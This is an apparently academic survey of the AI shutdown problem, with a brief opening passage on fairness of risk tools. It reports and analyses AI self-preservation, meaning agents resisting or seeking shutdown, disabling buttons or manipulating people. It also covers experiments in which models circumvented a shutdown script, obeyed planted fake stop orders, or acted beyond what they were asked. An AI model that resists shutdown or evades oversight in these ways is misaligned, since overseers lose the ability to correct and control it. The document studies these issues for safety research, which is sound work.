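This seems right about what "impossible" means here, but it leaves two difficulties. Judges must still decide the cases of defendants who come to court before the inequalities are gone, and the prospect of future equality doesn't help them choose which error to equalize now. Equal base rates are also a poor goal in themselves. A county could equalize its arrest rates by arresting more white people for minor offences. Both conditions could then be satisfied, but nobody would be better off. The goal has to be to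 remove injustice, which may also make base rates equal.

Whether the conflict persists also depends on which groups are compared. Bell and colleagues note that dividing people more finely, by race and sex together, never shrinks the largest difference in base rates and usually widens it. A reform that closed the gap between Black and white defendants could leave one between young men and older women. Some of those gaps have little to do with injustice. People tend to commit fewer crimes as they grow older, so base rates will probably always differ between the 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds that courts assess with the same tool.

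## Theorems on agents that resist or seek shutdown

People want an AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, to do its job well and to stop when they tell it to. These two conditions can conflict because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out, an agent that is off can't fetch the coffee. Even a harmless goal can therefore give an agent a reason to stop people from switching it off.

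Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, defined the task as designing an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The task would be easy without the third clause. A kettle meets the first two, and so does DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which has no information about its off switch and no way to reach it. The problem concerns more capable agents, which might disable the switch, copy themselves to another server, hide their mistakes or talk people out of pressing it.

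### From corrigibility to a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the problem in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Such a system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, repairs its safety measures or reports when they break, and makes sure that any new system it builds is corrigible too. They used shutdown, the crudest form of correction, as a simple model of the rest.

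They asked what utility function would make an expected-utility agent behave well around the button. A natural design combines two functions. The agent gets utility for its ordinary work while the button is unpressed, and a fixed amount, chosen by the designer, for shutting down once someone presses it.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from staying on and 4 from shutting down. People will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.1 if the agent interferes. Leaving it alone has an expected utility of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2, and interfering has 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. The difference is 1.2, which is the drop in probability times the gap in utility, 0.2 × 6. The agent will therefore interfere as long as the effort of interfering lowers its utility by less than 1.2.

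Raising the value of shutdown to 16 instead gives the agent a reason to seek shutdown. If it can make people press the button with probability 0.8, it gains 0.5 × 6 = 3. Soares and colleagues considered this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't press its own button might do something harmful to make people press it.

If shutdown is worth exactly 10, the agent has no reason to interfere either way. The designer has some room around that figure if either kind of interference lowers the value of staying on, say by 1. With these probabilities, Soares and colleagues' inequalities then imply that the agent tries to prevent the button press if shutdown is worth less than 5.5 and tries to cause it if shutdown is worth more than 10.4. In between, it leaves the button alone. But this safe range moves with the value of staying on. If a new opportunity raises that value to 20, the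 range becomes 15.5 to 20.4, and a shutdown value of 8, which used to be safe, now gives the agent a reason to resist.

### Leaving, preventing and causing

Thornley proved a more general result, which does not require the agent to attach numbers to outcomes as an expected-utility agent does. His agent has beliefs about where its actions lead and preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories (whole sequences of situations and actions). One assumption is that the agent reliably avoids an action if it prefers another that is available.

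If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects people to press it with probability g. Trying to prevent a press lowers this probability to f, and trying to cause one raises it to h. In the example above, f is 0.1, g is 0.3 and h is 0.8. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once; otherwise it carries on. The agent's choice changes the probability of a press but not what follows in either case.

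The theorem has six premises:

| Premise | What it requires | Who would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | A preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available | Someone who prefers tea to coffee until the café also offers water |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get next after each action, and judges the action by that | A driver who picks a turning without asking where the road goes |
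| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it is indifferent between them | An agent that would rather not have tampered with the button, other things being equal |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other | Someone who likes two films equally but cares which one is more likely to be showing |
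| Transitivity | The agent's preferences contain no cycles | Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the one instead of the other | Someone who wants to win but turns down better odds |

According to the theorem, an agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers carrying on to shutting down, and to get the button pressed if it prefers shutting down.

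Let U be what the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P what it expects if someone does. Each has three versions, which describe the same future and differ only in whether the agent left the button alone, tried to prevent the pressing or tried to cause it. By the two indifference premises, the agent doesn't care which version of U or of P it gets. By transitivity, an agent that prefers one version of U to the corresponding version of P prefers every version of U to every version of P.

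Suppose the agent prefers U to P. By Better Chances, it prefers a lottery that gives P with probability f to one that gives P with probability g or h. Better Chances compares lotteries over the same U and the same P, but the agent is indifferent between the versions, so we can substitute one for another. By Backward Induction, the agent expects its three actions to lead to these lotteries. It therefore prefers preventing to leaving and to causing, and it reliably prevents the pressing. If it prefers P to U, the same steps show that it reliably causes the pressing.

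The proof uses no utilities, so it establishes the direction of the agent's behaviour but not how much the agent would give up to act that way. It also doesn't cover an agent with no preference between carrying on and shutting down, which could satisfy all six premises and leave the button alone. It matters how easily a useful agent could fall into this trivial case.

### Why a useful agent is seldom neutral

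Thornley's Second Theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, so the agent's ranking of lotteries has no gaps. Under Completeness, an agent with no preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. By Transitivity, if it prefers Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y, and if it prefers X to Z, it also prefers Y to Z.

His example is an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer, at least among trajectories of the same length. Suppose it can discover zero to five facts and shut down early or late. There are then six short trajectories and six long ones, which make 36 pairs of one short and one long. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three or more facts to the short one, and the short one to a long life with one or none. So for each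 short trajectory, there is at most one long trajectory that the agent finds equally good. It can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and must have a preference in at least 30.

The same lesson applies to real agents, though their preferences would be less tidy. An agent that cares about many differences in how well it does its job will usually care whether it shuts down, and by the First Theorem it will then try to influence the button. A designer can remove this preference in one case by setting the value of shutdown equal to the value of staying on, but one more fact brings it back.

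Without Completeness, this argument fails. Just as a person might have no preference between a career in law and one in music, an agent might have no preference between a short life and a long one, no matter how many facts it could discover in each. The question is whether engineers can build a competent agent with such gaps in its preferences.

### What a patient agent will pay

So far, interfering with the button has changed only the probabilities. In practice, it also takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal, so interfering might not be worthwhile. The Third Theorem is about agents that care about later results as well as immediate ones.

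It replaces the premises about lotteries with Pareto Indifference and Patience, and keeps Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity. Pareto Indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between two trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. Patience requires the agent to give up some utility now for a large enough gain later, and to refuse some utility now if accepting it would reduce later utility enough.

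Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an extra day without discoveries before shutdown makes no difference to it. It then prefers "none today, 101 tomorrow, then shutdown" to "50 today, none tomorrow, then shutdown", and it is indifferent between the latter and "50 today, then shutdown". By Transitivity, it would give up the 50 facts today to delay shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow.

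The general proof has the same form. Suppose the agent will lose an amount e now to gain k times e later. Completeness leaves three possibilities. If the agent prefers its ordinary future to shutdown, it prefers the future with the loss and the later gain even more, so it will accept the loss to avoid shutdown. If it prefers shutdown to its ordinary future, it will give up some utility now to bring shutdown about. If it is indifferent, it will accept a loss either to avoid shutdown or to bring it about. More patient agents need a smaller k, so they give up more now for the same later gain. For a later gain of 100, an agent with k = 2 gives up 50 now, and one with k = 1.25 gives up 80.

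The comparison somewhat favours the theorem, because the agent that makes a sacrifice to avoid shutdown gets a better future than the one it started with. In the example, it receives 101 facts for its 50. The proof doesn't show that the agent would sacrifice as much to keep an ordinary future. It does show that when the agent has a lot to gain from staying on, we can't rely on the sacrifice involved to stop it from interfering with the button.

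Thornley concludes that there is a tradeoff between usefulness and safety, since the less patient an agent is, the less useful it can generally be. Developers could train impatient agents by giving smaller rewards for later results. This would work only if people can ensure that interfering with shutdown requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

### An agent that has been asked to stop

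For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. His quick review found none for which both answers are clearly yes. An agent that violates Backward Induction can't think even one step ahead, and one that violates Better Chances can hardly act sensibly when it is uncertain. Developers might manage to train an agent with cyclic preferences, but he can't see how the cycles would help keep it under control. Option Set Independence and Completeness are the starting points for the designs in the next section. The remaining candidate is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, since an agent could perhaps be unwilling to interfere with the button.

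Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, presses this point and does not dispute the other premises. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it. When asked to drop it, the dog does, because after hearing the request it prefers dropping the thing to eating it. In Thorstad's view, the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He adds an earlier stage at which people may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

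First, a shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs. People rarely ask a machine to stop without a reason, so the request is evidence that something may go badly wrong. Suppose the earlier agent, which values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, values a catastrophe at −100. If the request convinces it that staying on has a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, staying on is worth 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4, so the agent prefers to shut down.

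All six premises still hold after the request, so the theorem still applies. It now implies that the agent will try to get its button pressed, which Thornley's second clause forbids. Thorstad drops this prohibition from his version of the problem, because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe should encourage people to stop it.

This argument works only if the agent dislikes the same things as the people who ask it to stop. Soares and colleagues had described an agent that isn't sure what satisfies people and is built to find out and provide it. It might discover that drugs do. It would treat complaints as information about satisfaction, but it would still resist people who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. To an agent with the wrong goal, a request to stop is mainly a warning that someone is about to press the button. If the request raises the probability of pressing from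 0.3 to 0.9, and interfering still lowers it to 0.1, the gain from interfering quadruples, from 1.2 to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

Thorstad also suggests that the agent may care about the request itself. An agent that respects human preferences would prefer obeying an order to defying it, even if everything afterwards were the same. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

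Thornley had considered agents like this, and he doubts that anyone could be confident of having built one. Suppose developers train an agent by rewarding it for not blocking someone's path to the button, and it stops doing so. It may have learned to leave people in control of the button, or only not to block their path. In the second case, it could still mislead people, threaten them, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. "Button manipulation" has no simple definition, and nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which lesson the agent has learned. Soares and colleagues made a similar objection to penalties for deception, which they think encourage an agent to look for methods that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

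The aversion may also be too weak. Suppose that interfering after a request lowers the agent's utility by 2. This deters the agent when interfering gains 1.2 but not when it gains 4.8. If the agent later finds a project worth 100, the gain is 0.2 × 96 = 19.2 even at the original probabilities. An aversion that always prevented interference during training can therefore fail once the agent has much more to gain.

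Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause disasters and ignore pleas to stop. Thornley's argument that full alignment is hard shows that agents won't always do what people want. Dogs don't always obey either, and their owners don't fear being eaten. The argument doesn't show that agents will be indifferent to an urgent warning.

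Thorstad seems right that the premise isn't part of what makes an agent competent. A conscientious employee who would never sabotage her own dismissal can be excellent at her job, and the three clauses don't rule out an artificial agent like her. So the theorem doesn't prove that the clauses contradict one another.

But a slight departure from indifference doesn't remove the problem. An agent with a limited aversion to manipulation still interferes when the drop in the probability of a button press, multiplied by the gap in value, exceeds the aversion. An unlimited aversion would need a precise definition of manipulation, because almost everything an agent does, including its job, affects how likely people are to press the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra care to make a new system corrigible. Nobody would want to forbid this, even though it reassures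 the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button.

The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone, and his objections show that nobody can yet provide it by training an aversion to interfering with the button. Thorstad wants to know whether the theorem is evidence that future agents will resist shutdown on the way to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. That conclusion also requires the assumption that the agents will care little about human wishes, which the theorem does not support.

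### How many goals favour staying on

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask how likely a trained agent is to prefer staying on. They consider reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good behaviour, and assume that the system finishes training with a goal. They write this goal as a reward for each possible state of the world.

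An agent's behaviour in training can be consistent with many goals. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behaviour. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramár define an agent's training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which its training behaviour is optimal.

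The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. It can shut down, which leads to a final state that gives its reward once, or it can go on to other states, some of which it can revisit forever. The agent values future rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5, and the alternative is a room that gives 0.3 at every step. If the agent values each reward 10 percent less for every step of delay, staying in the room is worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, the room is worth 50 and shutdown 0.3, so the agent stays on. With positive rewards, the swap makes the agent stay on whenever it would otherwise have shut down. Because the room gives its reward repeatedly, shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward is higher, and the swap gives that higher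 reward to the room. But swapping doesn't always make an agent that stays on shut down. With 5 for the room and 4 for shutdown, the agent stays on both before and after the swap.

Because neither state occurred in training, the swapped goal fits the training as well as the original did. With n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on. For example, with three rooms and rewards of 5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the rooms and the shutdown state. Shutdown is best only in the 6 that give it the 5, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters. The counting step comes from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which shows that it works for many ways of making decisions, including ones far from optimal.

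Krakovna and Kramar get from "most goals" to "probably" by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the set. They would like future work to relax this simplification, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative and that the new situation shares no states with training.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that all goals consistent with an agent's past are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time would leave it because they know that stealing is wrong. If the assumption held, a goal that favours stealing the snake would be as likely as one that favours walking away, and the person's experience with goats and garden snakes would make no difference. Current AI systems instead learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases, often successfully. Thorstad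 expects them to do the same with shutdown requests.

The CoinRun result supports the view that trained agents don't acquire goals at random. An agent with a randomly chosen goal might have done anything in the changed level, but the actual agent pursued a goal that matched a regular feature of its training. It was the wrong feature, so the result also shows that systematic learning can fail. How often an agent will resist shutdown depends on which features it learned, and we can't determine that by counting possible goals.

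The assumption strongly affects how often the agent shuts down. If training made each of the 6 arrangements that favour shutdown nine times as likely as each of the other 18, the agent would shut down three times in four instead of one time in four. The swap would still work, and the theorem would still be true.

Similar power-seeking results have drawn the same complaint. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the earlier theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues describe what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values, which is little evidence of how that agent will behave. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also considers the predictive power of such results limited, but expects them to predict more where agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

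The theorem also assumes that the agent never shut down in training. Developers can change that, and Thorstad agrees that agents should get ample experience of shutdown requests. But agents might not apply what they learned to a new situation, which is the difficulty Thornley raised about training an aversion.

### What current models do

Thorstad summarizes the most thorough experiment he knows of, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Clearer instructions changed this a good deal:

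| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Dashes mark figures that Thorstad doesn't give. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the same setup in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first.

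Later results show less resistance, but still some. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and gave seven current models a way to check that a request came from the operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on software tasks, 3.6 percent on command-line tasks and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish their work.

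When the researchers removed the means of checking, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5 percent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 percent. These tests measure whether a model keeps working after a request to stop, but the theorems are about whether it would disable a button to protect a goal. The effect of clear instructions suggests that current models respond to the request itself, as Thorstad supposes. But because a few refusals remain, Thornley still lacks the assurance he asks for.

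An agent can also be too willing to stop. Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake shutdown orders for each model in files it read while working, and the models had no way to check who had sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the orders, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. The models that obeyed their operators most reliably were also the easiest for an outsider to shut down.

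## Agent designs that avoid the shutdown theorems, and their costs

Thornley's theorems apply only to agents and situations that meet their assumptions, so a designer can avoid them by violating an assumption. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, each of which removes the contradiction but may also remove something desirable.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined people guarding against a dangerous AI by keeping someone in a room with a finger on a detonator. An intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposed removing the motive to do so by making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

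Soares and colleagues applied the idea to the shutdown button. When someone presses it, the agent gets the value of shutting down plus a correction equal to what it expected from staying on minus what it expects from shutting down. The agent in the previous section valued staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, so its correction is 6. If people press the button with probability 0.3, its expected utility is 0.3 × (4 + 6) + 0.7 × 10 = 10. If it interferes and lowers the probability to 0.1, it still gets 10, minus any utility it loses by interfering. A new opportunity worth 20 would raise the correction to 16, so the agent would still have nothing to gain by interfering, as it could if the shutdown value were fixed.

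This agent violates Option Set Independence because it values the same shutdown at 10 when it has a project worth 10 and at 20 when it has a project worth 20. It would therefore choose another outcome worth 15 over shutdown in the first case but not in the second.

The agent also has no reason to keep its button working, because it expects a utility of 10 whether or not the button works. If checking the wiring would lower its utility by 0.1, it won't check. If using the button's cable for something else would raise its utility by 0.2, it will take the cable. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch among the aims of this research, but the correction alone doesn't achieve it. A designer could reward upkeep separately, but would then have to specify everything that counts as upkeep, including maintaining the buttons of any new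 systems the agent builds.

The correction also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever stop it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the agent finishes it and −20 if someone stops it halfway, while plan B is worth 9 if finished and 0 if stopped. With a 0.3 chance that someone presses the button, A is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 and B is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so an uncorrected agent picks B. The correction makes each plan worth the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so A is worth 10, B is worth 9, and the agent picks A.

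Utility indifference therefore exactly satisfies the ban on preventing or causing a button press. But people wanted that ban so that they could stop the agent safely, and an agent that neglects the button or leaves a plan half-finished defeats that purpose. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that any proposal met all their requirements.

### Making the agent unsure what people want

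*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, though it isn't told exactly what that is. The robot can act on a plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. For example, it might think the plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20.

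| Robot's choice | Plan is good (80%) | Plan is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is better than acting by 4, the expected harm she prevents (0.2 × 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always chooses what is better for her. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

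All six premises of Thornley's First Theorem can hold for this robot, but its situation differs from the one he models. In his model, the agent's choice affects the probability of a press but not what follows. Here, the plan is worth 10 if the human could have pressed the switch and didn't. If the robot has disabled the switch, the plan is worth only 4 on average, because the absence of a press is then no evidence of the plan's value. The robot has reason to wait only because it gains from the human's judgment, so a switch that went off at random would give it none. With a 20 percent chance of a random shutdown, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting at once.

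Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and the robot defers only if e is below a third. A more confident robot, which gives the plan a 99 percent chance of being worth 10, defers only if the human errs less than about 2 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer. They point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child an off switch.

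Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, identify another source of apparent error. Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two answers they prefer, with no option to say that neither is better. Someone with no preference may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot interprets this as unreliability, so it has less reason to defer.

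A designer can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that distrusts good evidence about what its customer wants will propose the wrong plans. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but lowered its value, more so when it had more plans to choose from.

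*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two reasons why such agents might not defer. They might not value learning, and even if they do, they might not be certain to learn what we actually prefer. The first reason matters because the proof resembles a theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility may turn down free information, just as some people decline a free genetic test. The second reason applies even to an ideal learner, as the figures for a fallible human show.

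Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information also cause trouble. If the human errs 5 percent of the time, waiting is worth 7.4 to the first robot. If the robot could disable the switch, learn her preferences perfectly from her emails and then decide, it would get 8.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because the human may know too little to make the right decision. Suppose a robot could delete a file. Only the robot knows whether a backup exists, and only the human knows whether she still needs the contents. All four combinations are equally likely.

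| Value of deleting the file | Backup exists | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| She no longer needs it | 10 | 10 |
| She still needs it | 3 | −20 |

If the robot always asks, a human who needs the file refuses, because deletion is worth −8.5 to her on average. The average payoff is then 5. If the robot asks only when there is no backup, and otherwise deletes the file without asking, the average payoff is 5.75. So under the best joint policy, the robot deletes the file without asking her half the time.

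In this example the robot could tell her about the backup. But Garber and colleagues found that adding a limited communication channel or giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. They also proved that the robot can always defer if it sees only a garbled version of what the human sees.

In the off-switch game, the conflict disappears when the human is reliable and knows whatever the robot knows. But people build capable agents partly to do things they can't check themselves, and the case for deference is weakest for those tasks. It is also weak when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when people would most need to switch it off.

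### Removing preferences between long and short runs

Thornley's own proposal drops Completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers discovering three facts to two if it shuts down at the same time in both cases, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths. When it can choose how long to run, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

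Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximizes expected utility as if nothing it did could change its chances of shutting down at any given time. It will still buy a tool that improves its work, but it won't spend resources to delay its shutdown.

An October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes an agent writing a legal brief. The agent has a 65 percent chance of shutting down early, with a brief that scores 3, and a 35 percent chance of shutting down late, with one that scores 9. If it spends time writing a script, the chances become 25 and 75 percent, but the scores fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, so an agent that maximized its score would write it. An agent with Neutrality+ would not, because the script makes the brief worse at either shutdown time.

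The training method comes from Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. The agent faces the same environment for many rounds and can't tell which round it is in. Its basic reward is the score it achieved divided by the best possible score for the length it chose. The trainers multiply this by

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the round, k is the number of available lengths and n is how often the agent has already chosen this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of the first two rounds. In round three the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. An agent that always chose the long run would be down to a fifth of the basic reward by round 32. Since it can't keep count and alternate, its best policy is to choose each length half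 the time and work well in both.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way in gridworlds, small grids of squares on which an agent moves around collecting coins of different values. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown by some number of steps. They scored the agents on two measures:

- Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices between lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. A split of 78 to 22 scores 0.76.
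- Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. An agent that splits its choices evenly, and collects every available coin in short runs and 75 percent of their value in long ones, scores 0.875.

They compared these agents with others that they rewarded simply for coins, using two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C. On grids that the agents had not seen in training, the averages were:

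| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward for coins | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, reward for coins | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The higher Usefulness surprised the researchers. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids but worse on new ones, and the researchers suspect that random choice kept the other agents from memorizing the training grids.

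Gridworld agents can't plot against anyone, so tests on language models matter more. The researchers reran theirs after discovering that the order of the options had partly driven their earlier results. In the new tests, models learned to choose between shutdown times fairly evenly, with Neutrality between 0.65 and 0.88. The researchers then offered them gambles like the legal brief, which had not appeared in training. These are the shares of answers that paid to delay shutdown:

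| Model | Ordinary reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% |

Training moved every model in the intended direction, but each still paid to be shut down later in at least about two thirds of its answers. When paying gained little, the rates fell by a further 17 to 27 percentage points, and two models paid less than half the time. Thornley's proof derives Neutrality+ from POST together with other conditions, and these models had at best learned POST roughly.

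Neutrality+ stops an agent from sacrificing performance to avoid shutdown, but not from avoiding shutdown in a way that also improves its work at every trajectory length. In a reply under the *Towards Shutdownable Agents* post, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create helpers. He expects that such an agent wouldn't sacrifice performance to hide them, so people would probably notice.

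Dropping Completeness also causes problems elsewhere in decision theory. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between the two trades gains her one apple and one orange on average, which she would like. Yet she won't prefer the result of either trade to what she had. Lederman proved that agents with many such gaps in their preferences must give up one of two plausible principles. Under Negative Dominance, an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Under Independence, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

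An agent with Neutrality+ violates Independence, as the legal brief shows. Suppose the agent must decide about the script before a coin toss. On heads, the gamble goes ahead as before. On tails, whatever it decided, it has an equal chance of shutting down early with a score of 10 and late with a score of 0. Its average scores are now:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 6.0 | 3.7 |
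| Write the script | 7.0 | 4.2 |

Writing the script now improves the average outcome for both shutdown times, because delaying shutdown moves cases from the earlier group to the later one. The agent therefore gives something up to delay shutdown, although it would refuse if it already knew that the coin had landed heads. Lederman shows that a consistent theory can do without Independence, so this behavior isn't contradictory, but it leaves a gap in the design's protection.

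### Coins the agent doesn't collect

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents sacrifice too much for safety. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins, or five if it presses the delay button. Suppose it can collect one coin in two steps or ten in five. An agent that always presses the button collects ten, while an agent that chooses each length half the time averages 5.5. Both get a perfect Usefulness score, because each collects everything available in the time it chose. The loss grows without limit as more coins are added to the longer run.

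He compares the reasoning to a bad argument against paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores how not paying affects your chance of going to jail, just as a neutral agent ignores how its actions affect how long it will run.

An agent that chooses at random between two run lengths loses at most about half the coins. A neutral agent can lose far more when a better chance of a long run costs coins. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of a short run worth 10 coins and a 1 percent chance of a long run worth 1,000, and it could swap those chances by giving up one coin in either case. A neutral agent declines the swap, so it expects about 20 coins instead of about 989.

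Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would match the intuitive notion of usefulness better than their measure does. They don't use expected coins because an agent would have to choose the longer run every time to score well, and they want to remove that preference. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and the researchers plan to test this.

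A neutral agent loses little if people decide how long it runs, because it does its best with the time they give it. The loss arises when the agent has to do something to keep running, such as renewing the lease on its server. Thornley's third clause requires an agent that "otherwise pursues its goals competently". POST satisfies this clause if competence means working well in the time available. If competence also includes securing the time a job needs, POST violates the clause, and safe shutdown still conflicts with competence.

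### Putting the shutdown order above everything else

A fixed penalty for disobedience fails once the agent's work is valuable enough, just as a limited aversion to manipulation does. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that obedience has to be infinitely more important than the work, which means giving up the Archimedean property, roughly the assumption that any value can be traded against any other at some rate. They propose lexical priority, under which the agent first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers its work only to break ties. They argue that this solves the shutdown problem.

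Lexical priority for obedience does settle the case in which someone has given an order and the agent can certainly obey it. It causes problems when an order is only possible. Suppose the chance that an order arrives and the agent misses it is one in a million if the agent works, and one in ten million if it sits idle and listens. A lexical agent compares these probabilities first and considers how much work it could do only to break exact ties, which are rare between real options. It therefore keeps listening and never starts work.

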